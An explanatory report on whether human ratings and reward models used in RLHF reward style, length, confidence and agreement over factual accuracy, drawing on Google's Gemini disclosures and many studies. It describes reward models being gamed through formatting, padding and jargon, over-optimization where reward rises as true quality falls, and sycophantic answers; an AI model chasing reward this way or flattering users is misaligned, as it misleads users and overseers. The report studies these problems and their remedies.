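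In the same report, Google emphasizes search and factuality benchmarks when it explains how it improved factuality. It doesn't discuss preference data there, although the general post-training may also have helped.

Google gave similar information to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which asks AI companies about their models and scores their answers for transparency. In the center's *Google Transparency Report*, from December 2025, Google again lists human preference data and says it trained Gemini 2.5 Pro with reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback". The critic is probably an automated judge.

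The practice continued with Gemini 3. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), last updated on July 2, 2026, covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, including Gemini 3.5 Flash. The European Union requires developers to publish such summaries. Google's summary lists three types of post-training data: instruction-tuning, reinforcement learning and human-preference data. Google also says it trains AI models on data from users, including their chats with the Gemini apps.

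### What Google hasn't disclosed

According to these documents, Google uses human ratings to train at least one Gemini model, which contradicts its press statement if the statement is read as covering all human ratings. But the statement was about particular raters. It could still be true if GlobalLogic's workers only evaluate finished answers and other people supply the preference data.

A developer that trains a model on its test questions can no longer trust the test. For some safety evaluations, Google keeps the test data strictly separate from the training data and lets only general findings influence training. It could do the same with the ratings from GlobalLogic.

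However, Google trained RankEmbed, a Search model, on scores that it also used to measure quality. The GlobalLogic workers' union says their work includes training as well as rating, although workers often can't see what happens to their ratings. So it is quite possible that Google has trained a Gemini model on some GlobalLogic ratings, but no public document confirms this.

When Stanford CRFM asked Google for its main sources of new human-generated data, Google declined to name any, citing safety and security. When asked what instructions it gives the workers who produce this data, it described only general principles, such as providing "verified instructions". It said that workers should earn more than the local living wage but didn't say how much they earn or where they live. Stanford CRFM gave Google zero points for each of these answers.

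Google argues that details about training data could help people attack its models. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the names of its suppliers, because someone could take a job at one and deliberately submit misleading ratings. It is a much weaker argument for not saying whether GlobalLogic's ratings are used for training, because the press has already named the firm and anyone who wanted to plant false ratings could apply there now.

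The EU summary is also inconclusive. Google says there that some of its other data comes "directly from its workforce", but doesn't say whether this includes people who work for contractors. Nor does Google name any supplier of preference data in the summary.

Google has not said how it currently weighs factuality against style, or whether it excludes accuracy judgments from raters who say they don't know the subject. Even if Google confirmed that GlobalLogic's ratings train Gemini, outsiders would need both pieces of information to predict whether those ratings make Gemini's answers more accurate.

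## What raters reward: studies of human judgement

If Google trains Gemini on human preferences, the effect on accuracy depends on what people prefer. Researchers can study these preferences without Google's data, by checking raters' work or by showing raters answers with known errors. Three influential studies from 2023 used models that are now obsolete and made cruder mistakes than current models, so the error rates they reported are out of date. Their findings about people are more likely to still apply, because raters still judge long answers in a few minutes.

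### How much an error costs

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked what a single overall score captures. They collected 900 product descriptions, how-to guides and summaries of news articles, mostly written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained each of ten kinds of error. These included factual errors, bad formatting, repetition, refusing a reasonable request and inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes a fact in the article. Other crowdworkers scored the same texts overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

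A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score:

overall score ≈ baseline − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀.

Each e is 1 if raters found that kind of error and 0 if they didn't, and each w is the number of points that error takes off the score. Hosking and colleagues used a version called Lasso, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Six of the ten kinds of error kept a nonzero weight. Refusing to answer lowered the score the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it by much less.

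The four errors with no weight each appeared in under 1% of the texts, so the regression had little data on them, and the result doesn't show that people don't mind harmful answers, for example. The low weight on factual errors may also be partly a statistical effect. Raters agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals), and noise in a predictor generally makes its weight look smaller than it is.

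The regression also can't distinguish raters who don't care about the truth from raters who care but miss the error. The researchers' next experiment suggests that missed errors are a large part of the problem.

### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions about style. One was to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. A third was to use simple words, and a fourth was to use technical language. The models wrote 1,500 answers in total, some of them without any style instruction.

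Because a change of style might change how many errors an answer really contained, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the percentages of answers in which each group found a factual error:

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
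| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

As answers became more assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have picked the assertive style as the most accurate of the first three styles, though it was probably the least accurate.

The researchers' own figures are rough. They checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is just two or three answers, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to explain this way. The cautious answers were also shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong, so they may have had fewer errors per answer without better factual precision.

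Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers reported. This suggests that a confident tone misleads people more than complex language does, at least in texts like these.

Raters also gave assertive answers slightly higher overall scores and gave cautious ones the lowest. Across all answers, perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. This preference is partly reasonable, because an answer written as if the topic were unfamiliar is often less useful. But a model trained on these scores could also learn to drop warnings that readers need.

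Hosking and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence that training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more assertive. They compared Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, a Cohere model trained on preference scores without RLHF. When the two models' answers had similar quality scores, Llama 2's were more assertive. The models also differed in size, training data and much else, so the comparison can't show that RLHF caused the difference. It does show that a model can earn good scores while sounding less assertive.

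### Planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled the errors more directly. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number and seriousness of factual errors, and the quality of the English. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions. 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji call this second group experts, although they weren't specialists in the subjects.

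The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every kind of answer starts at 1000 and gains points by winning comparisons.

| Type of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, with grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 |
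| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Among crowdworkers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its Elo rating by 121 points, while adding several major errors lowered it by only 66. Among experts, the drops were 133 and 270 points. Under the Elo formula, counting a tie as half a win, a correct answer would beat one of the same length with major errors about 59% of the time among crowdworkers and 83% among experts.

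It's tempting to conclude that polished writing fooled the crowdworkers, but many of the major errors were ridiculous. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with a practice called "Floga" that combines yoga with playing the flute. A person who read this carefully would notice. Inattention explains the results better, since people who choose nearly at random will leave every answer with a rating near 1000. The crowdworkers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but nothing made them read during that time. (Some may have liked the joke.)

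Raters who prefer longer answers may be rewarding factual recall as well as style, since a 100-word answer usually contains more facts than a 50-word one. But if raters barely notice errors, a model can earn the same reward by adding false claims.

### Answers that agree with the user

People may also prefer an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. When a model habitually seeks approval this way, researchers call it sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origins in 15,000 human choices from a public dataset made by the AI company Anthropic.

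They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more authoritative, friendlier or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then predicted the human choice from these comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference between the two scores broken down into features. The model predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

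Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though authoritativeness sometimes predicted their choices better. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, so an answer with an advantage in one feature might be preferred 56% of the time instead of 50%. GPT-4 was used to judge which answer was more truthful, so an error that both GPT-4 and the rater missed would not appear in the results as a rater's mistake.

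Sharma and colleagues then tested whether people would choose a convincing falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions, from easy ones such as "an object at rest has no energy" to harder ones such as the belief that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous. For each one, five crowdworkers compared an answer that explained the mistake with one that defended it, and were told not to look anything up. A model told to deceive people wrote the false answers, and the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts.

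People usually chose the correct answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This tests persuasion more than flattery, because the crowdworkers hadn't stated the false belief themselves. The test was also deliberately difficult, since a chatbot doesn't normally write thousands of drafts of a false answer and keep the best one.

Anthropic trained Claude 2 using a reward model that had learned partly from human choices. For 45% of the hardest misconceptions, this reward model scored the false answer higher than a full correction. When the correct answer was only a short reply with no explanation, such as "I don't think that's right", it scored the false answer higher 95% of the time across all difficulty levels.

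A newer analysis suggests that raters favor agreement less than some people feared. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a current model to judge answers in the same Anthropic dataset and two others, measuring how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the two tied in the remaining cases. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in votes from Chatbot Arena, the public site later renamed LMArena, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries.

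Much of this preference was harmless. When users made correct factual claims, which a model should agree with, the gap was over 14 points in both the Anthropic and the Chatbot Arena data. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but 3.4 in the Anthropic data, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The preference seems to depend a great deal on who is choosing and what they have been asked to do. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, so they may enjoy being told they were right in a personal dispute.

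Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a preference for justified agreement could still cause problems if a model learned from it to agree in general. But preference data may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures how closely training examples match a pattern of sycophancy inside a model, and reports that preference data is not consistently more sycophantic than the examples used for instruction tuning.

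### Why style is easier to reward

Raters can tell that an answer is long, confident or neatly arranged just by reading it, but checking whether it is true takes time that they often have little reason to spend.

Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 to look for errors in each pair of answers, and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes on each pair, while also looking for several other kinds of error. Someone who spent ten minutes on a pair would have earned £3.60 an hour. The freelancers who checked biographies claim by claim for the FActScore study cost about $4 per biography, roughly ten times as much per text.

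This may explain why the crowdworkers in this study reported far fewer errors than the researchers found, even though they were allowed to use a search engine. None of the three studies from 2023 gave similar raters different amounts of time or different access to sources, so they can't show how much more time or better access would help. The pay suggests that lack of time was at least part of the problem.

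The developer then can't see the problem from a single overall score. Hosking and colleagues needed thousands of separate judgments about errors to estimate what raters had rewarded in their overall scores.

As models improve, fewer of their answers contain errors, so a rater who goes by style will choose a false answer less often. But the remaining errors are harder to find. A current model is much more likely to get a date slightly wrong than to recommend ten cups of coffee, and a rater in a hurry will probably miss the error. Pairs in which only one answer has such an error are the ones that could teach a model to be more accurate. The 2026 analysis of sycophancy doesn't establish how well raters judge these pairs, because it measured agreement with users rather than the ability to spot mistakes, and the Anthropic answers date from 2022.

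### Rating format without rewarding falsehood

Google defended its rule for GlobalLogic's raters by saying that the raters would judge only the parts of a prompt they understood. This assumes that people can judge one quality of an answer without being influenced by another. Hosking and colleagues tested a similar assumption by sometimes showing raters an answer that a model had written for a different question. For example, an accurate guide to changing a tire might appear under a question about baking bread. Raters should mark the guide as irrelevant but still accurate.

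Raters did call these answers irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them. The researchers suspect that people form an early impression of an answer and let it influence their other judgements. But the impression didn't affect ratings for formatting, repetition or refusal. Raters seem to have judged easily visible qualities separately and relied on their general impression for facts they hadn't checked.

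Wu and Aji also asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. The crowdworkers still judged accuracy poorly. They gave short answers with several major errors almost the same accuracy rating (955) as short correct answers (963). The experts were much better at recognizing errors, though they still missed some.

For language, the crowdworkers gave correct answers a score of 1036 and equally long answers with major errors 1023. Such a small penalty for false content is reasonable in a rating of language. The experts gave the correct answers 1109 and the ones with major errors 1010, apparently letting the factual errors lower their opinion of the writing.

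This evidence gives Google's defense some support. A non-expert can probably rate formatting without favoring false answers, as long as that rating stays separate, but the same person's rating of accuracy may be of little use. None of these experiments used Google's instruction, so they can't show how often its raters leave a question about accuracy blank instead of guessing.

Changing the instructions may help a little. Some of the crowdworkers who looked for specific errors in the first experiment also gave an overall score, and their scores followed the errors more closely than those of people who hadn't seen the list of errors to look for. Asking raters to check the facts before they choose takes almost no effort, although it can't help them notice an error they don't know enough to recognize.

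### How many raters are enough

Developers can also collect several ratings of each answer. This reduces random error quickly, as an example from outside language shows. In a dataset of drawings cited by *PainterBench* (2026), two people's ratings of the same drawing's creativity had a correlation of only 0.39. The reliability of an average of k ratings is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two single ratings. With eight ratings, the reliability rises to 0.84.

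Reliability here means that another group of similar people would probably give similar averages. It doesn't mean that the averages are right. Suppose every rating equals the answer's true quality, plus a bias b that all raters share, plus random error with standard deviation s. The expected squared error of an average of k ratings is then

b² + s²/k.

Adding raters shrinks only the second term. If b is 0.5 points and s is 1 point, the typical error falls from 1.1 points with one rater to 0.6 with ten and 0.5 with a hundred, and more raters cannot reduce it below 0.5. If people trust assertive answers too much, a larger group will give a more precise average rating, but that rating will still be too high for assertive answers.

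A majority vote can miss factual errors more often than a single rater does. If raters work independently and each has a 30% chance of noticing an error, a majority of five will notice it only 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 only about 2% of the time. But at least one of the five will notice it 83% of the time. Hosking and colleagues recorded the most common judgement among each answer's raters, so an error that only one of four people noticed didn't count. This rule may explain part of the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers. A developer who cares about accuracy would do better to investigate any error that one rater reports with a source, even if several others missed it.

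The study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology on evaluating models concerns random variation and disagreement among raters, not mistakes they share. According to The Decoder, the best number of raters per example depends on what a developer wants to measure. A developer should use many examples with a few raters each to check whether a model matches the majority's answer, but fewer examples with many more raters each to capture the whole range of opinion.

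Earlier studies differ on whether to collect more ratings per item, but they measured different things. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that on a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison of two models easier to reproduce. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that when ranking systems by quality, rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each.

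One rating per answer can be enough if a developer only wants a model's average score. Let t be the standard deviation of true quality across answers, and s the standard deviation of the error in a single rating. With N answers and K ratings of each, the variance of the average is t²/N + s²/(NK). If the total number of ratings, B = NK, is fixed, this equals (Kt² + s²)/B, which is smallest when K is 1. The developer therefore gets a more precise average by rating new answers than by rating the same answers again. Measuring how people disagree about a particular answer requires more than one rating of it.

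The calculation assumes that the random error in each rating is independent, but raters have consistent habits, such as being strict. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) takes these habits into account and finds that the best number of raters per item rises from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. A company that gets thousands of ratings from a few dozen people therefore has less evidence than it would from the same number of independent ratings.

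### Raters who use AI

All of these calculations assume that the ratings come from people. On September 22, 2026, Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do work meant to improve OpenAI's models. Cox relied on internal documents and interviews with contractors. According to IBTimes Australia's summary of the report, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, some projects can involve more than 10,000 people, and one worker said that colleagues used AI "all the time".

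Mercor, a firm that supplies some of the contractors, said that it prohibits this and immediately removes anyone it catches. Under the guidelines, reviewers of contractors' work are not supposed to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and should look instead for signs such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work. Nobody has published an estimate of how many ratings came from AI. Accounts from a few anonymous workers can show that the practice exists, but not how common it is.

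Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Random choices do limited damage. If careful raters would prefer the better answer 80% of the time and a fifth of raters choose at random, raters overall still choose the better answer 74% of the time. If that fifth always picks the worse answer, the figure falls to 64%.

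Raters' secret use of AI could raise or lower accuracy. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 rated correct answers 621 points above equally long answers with major errors, while the crowdworkers rated them 66 points above. A careless rater who asks a chatbot may therefore catch more errors than one working alone. But GPT-4 also rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, and raters who rely on the same chatbot will all share its bias.

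A company might not notice that its raters are secretly using a chatbot, because their ratings could look unusually reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed with each other at 0.51, while the crowdworkers and experts agreed at 0.08. If a manager treats agreement as a sign of quality, a team whose members all use the same chatbot will look better than a team whose members make their own judgements.

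## What reward models learn from ratings

People who compare answers notice formatting more easily than factual errors, and a reward model trained on their choices can develop an even stronger bias toward style because its only input is the text. It can detect a numbered list in almost any answer, but a wrong date only if it learned the correct one earlier in training.

### How a shortcut forms

A reward model can learn a style bias even when the raters have none. For example, raters might compare numbered lists with paragraphs, where only one answer in each pair is correct, and pick the correct answer 80% of the time regardless of format. If the list is correct in 70% of the pairs because most lists come from a stronger language model, raters will choose the list 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. A reward model that can detect lists but not errors will then learn to score lists about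 0.49 higher, the difference at which the logistic function gives 62%.

Favoring lists helps a reward model identify correct answers as long as lists are correct more often than other answers, but it stops helping once the language model learns to write its wrong answers as lists too.

A bonus of 0.49 is small, but the reward model applies it every time. If a list and a paragraph had the same content, the raters in this example would split evenly, but the reward model would always score the list higher. Training can then magnify the bonus, especially when β is small.

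In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found evidence of a similar shortcut based on length. They trained reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by votes on the website Stack Exchange. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both a good reply and a deliberately poor one.

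| Dataset | How often the longer answer won | Correlation of reward with length | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27.2% |

Raters preferred longer answers only somewhat more often than shorter ones, yet the reward models' scores followed length closely. When Singhal and colleagues tracked the scores during training, the two answers in most pairs kept nearly equal scores, so the reward models had learned little from those pairs. Where the scores differed clearly, they mostly favored the longer answer, even when raters had chosen the shorter one. This suggests that much of what the reward models learned came from a small set of easy examples in which the longer answer won.

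### How much of the reward was length

Singhal and colleagues then trained small Llama models against these reward models, and the last column of the table shows the results. They grouped the answers from before and after training by similar length, then measured how much the reward rose within each group. Any rise within a group must come from something other than length. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or word fragments), and almost none of the gain in reward remained after this adjustment. The figure for Stack may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

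Another experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, automated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training against the real reward model. The figures for the other two datasets were just as close.

Training on length with RLHF must have changed something besides length that the judges liked. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model on WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the model trained on length won more often with answers averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and pushed the model toward more descriptive answers. They didn't measure whether the answers became more accurate, and their models are now very old.

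### Testing one feature at a time

In ordinary data, a longer answer may also be a better one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from quality by comparing answers that differed mainly in one feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and the original, helps cancel out any side effects of rewriting.

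One study tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 pairs of answers for each. Four reward models scored the answers, and three people judged each pair. Hired raters judged most of the pairs, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise.

The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, and people did about as often. The reward models were also no more likely than people to prefer sycophantic responses. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

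The reward models' preference for jargon may partly come from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it. Experts use jargon, so some of those answers may have won because they were better informed. When jargon was the main difference between two answers, people usually chose the one without it, but the reward models seem to have learned to reward the jargon itself.

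On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of pairs. That figure partly reflects disagreement among the people. The published agreement rates imply that all three people agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs with a clear majority. Such disagreement is a weaker explanation for the gap between 60.1% and 33.7%, because random votes would have pushed the human figure toward 50%.

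The reward models scored the vaguer version higher in about 61% of pairs. A vague claim such as "exercise supports health" is hard to get wrong, so training a language model on these scores might raise its factual precision, the share of its claims that are true, while giving the reader less information.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined more kinds of formatting. In nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Voters also favored bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4 favored the same features, usually more strongly than voters did, and also favored emojis and links, which voters didn't.

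The researchers then removed one kind of formatting at a time from 200 answers and had several models compare each edited answer with the original. The table shows how often the models chose the original. An unbiased model would choose it about 50% of the time.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
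| OffsetBias, made by debiasing FsfairX | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

Zhang and colleagues also tested how little data it takes to create a bias. They deleted all pairs containing bold text or lists from a dataset of about 71,600 pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answers were identical except for a list, and labeled the answer with the list as the winner. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, which is 100 pairs at most, the reward model preferred lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, the rate was 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

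These pairs probably had such a large effect because their answers differed only in whether they used a list, and no other pairs in the dataset contained lists. A hundred ordinary ratings in which the rater happened to prefer an answer with a list would probably have much less effect. Still, a developer could easily miss a hundred unusual pairs in a dataset this size.

The bias carried over to language models. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train a version of Llama 3 on answers ranked by each of four reward models. All four resulting models used more bold text and lists, even the one trained with a reward model whose own training data had contained neither. The effect was larger when the language model kept writing new answers during training for the reward model to score. Adding bold text is usually easier than improving an answer's content, so training is likely to raise the reward that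 way first. The experiment did not measure whether the answers stayed accurate.

### Choosing between a correct answer and a polished one

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested accuracy directly. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly replacing "superposition". Adding a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

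For factual questions, the benchmark starts with a correct answer from GPT-4o and a version of it with planted errors. GPT-4o then writes both answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as bold text and lists. "Normal" accuracy is how often a reward model scores the correct answer higher when both have the same style. "Easy" accuracy is the same measure for pairs where the correct answer is more detailed or formatted, and "hard" accuracy is for pairs where the wrong answer is. Guessing would score 50% on all three.

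| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The first model had the highest overall score in 2024, but it did slightly worse than guessing on hard pairs, where style favored the wrong answer. SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests a bias toward short, plain answers. A high score on hard pairs therefore doesn't prove that a reward model ignores style.

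Reward models have improved a lot since then. The last two rows come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an average of 92.8% for the best model in that series. This is the average of the easy, normal and hard scores, so the hard score must be at least 78%, even if the other two were perfect.

Style bias explains only part of the remaining errors. The last model in the table picks the wrong answer 14% of the time when the styles match and 30% of the time on hard pairs, so removing its style bias would fix about half of its errors on hard pairs. To fix the rest, the model would have to get better at recognizing mistakes in the answers.

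The overall scores also reflect factual accuracy less than they seem to, because they include results on mathematics, code and safety. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on debiasing reward models, only 129 of the benchmark's 1,327 prompts test for factual errors in general answers.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a larger factuality test, with 475 prompts. A reward model has to pick the one accurate answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model in the published table scored 87.2%, and the best Skywork model scored 84.6%. The test doesn't control for style. It also relies on two language models to decide which answers are accurate, and uses an answer only if they agree. Errors that both models miss can end up in answers labeled accurate, so the test provides little evidence of how well reward models detect the mistakes that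 are hardest to catch.

A better reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 finished answers to each prompt, and the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The factuality scores were the best predictor. But when they used 17 reward models for RLHF, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. The results depended more on whether the reward model and the language model had come from the same original model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

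### Over-optimization

Over-optimization happens when training keeps raising the reward after the true quality of the answers has started to fall. A reward model is most reliable on answers like those that raters compared. Training makes the language model's answers less like those, so the reward model may give high scores to answers with flaws that raters never saw.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Let x be the increase in average answer length, in standard deviations of the original length, and suppose the answers' true quality is 2x − x². Extra detail helps until x is 1, and after that it is mostly padding. Suppose also that raters saw few answers longer than this, so the reward model learned only that longer is better and gives a reward of x. If lengths follow a bell curve, the KL divergence from the starting model is x²/2. Training with a KL penalty of weight β then maximizes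 x − βx²/2, which gives x = 1/β.

| β | Extra length (x) | Reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | −8 |

The last two reductions in β make the answers worse, but a developer who watched only the reward would think that every reduction had improved the model.

Singhal and colleagues cite earlier research in which heavy optimization produced badly distorted summaries, and other work in which people's preference for the answers fell once the reward passed a certain level. Factual precision could fall before people's approval does, because raters may like a longer answer without noticing that it contains an extra error.

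Developers can limit the damage by using a larger β, by stopping training early, or by collecting new ratings of the model's current answers, as Google did for the first Gemini models. New ratings can train the reward model to penalize padding that raters notice, but not errors they miss.

### Penalties, new data and separate scores

The simplest way to offset a reward model's bias toward long answers is to subtract points for length. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed on two of the three datasets because the reward stopped rising. On the third, RLCD, the penalty shortened the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but automated judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary RLHF only 44% of the time. Those judges may also be biased toward long answers, so the actual loss in quality could be smaller.

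Another approach is to balance the data so that long answers win no more often than short ones. On Stack, this made answers shorter than they had been before RLHF, and the judges preferred them to answers from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation between reward and length but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, apparently because the model had relied mostly on length. On RLCD, most of the correlation remained even after balancing.

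Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs to teach the reward model to reject a feature. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. They used 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature. The reward model's disagreement with people fell by 22.7 percentage points for vagueness and 17.0 for jargon. It fell by 3.4 points for length and rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, but with so few test pairs, these three changes could easily be due to chance.

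The repair barely changed scores on a general benchmark, but the result for lists suggests a risk. The reward models' preference for lists was already about as strong as people's, and training on the new pairs may have made it too weak. Developers should therefore check what people prefer before correcting a supposed bias.

A reward model can also have separate heads that score content and format. Zhang and colleagues trained one whose two scores together predicted people's choices. They added a term to the training objective that kept the content score from correlating with the amount of bold text or the number of list items and encouraged the format score to correlate with them. The developer can then drop the format score and train the language model on the content score.

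This nearly removed the bias, reducing the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 54.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54.0%. At first, correcting for bold text also lowered accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons from 98.3% to 84.2%, because bold text was too rare in the data to give a stable correlation. Sorting the training pairs by whether they contained the format brought accuracy back to 98.0%. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists worked much less well. It removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse on every part of the benchmark.

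Most of these remedies work only on features that a developer has thought to measure. OffsetBias, for example, corrected the reward model FsfairX for several other biases, but the model's preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%.

Scoring correctness separately helps only if the score actually measures correctness. Liu and colleagues tested Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a very large reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores clearly separated good answers from bad ones only in the safety tests. In mathematics and code, the scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily. Google's 2023 reward model for Gemini, which had a separate factuality score, could have had the same weakness.

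### Automated judges

An automated judge has much the same problem as a reward model, even if it was never trained on a particular company's ratings. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models preferred the more sycophantic version of a response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. On the factuality test in *RewardBench 2*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.5%, nine points below a much smaller reward model from Skywork. Current models are much more capable, so they may well make fewer of these mistakes.

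Google warns about biases in models used as judges, in guidance that Lagonsin described in October 2026. Such a judge may favor long or well-formatted answers, or change its verdict when two answers swap places. It may also give higher scores to its own answers or to those of related models, which would be a problem if a company used one version of its model to judge the next.

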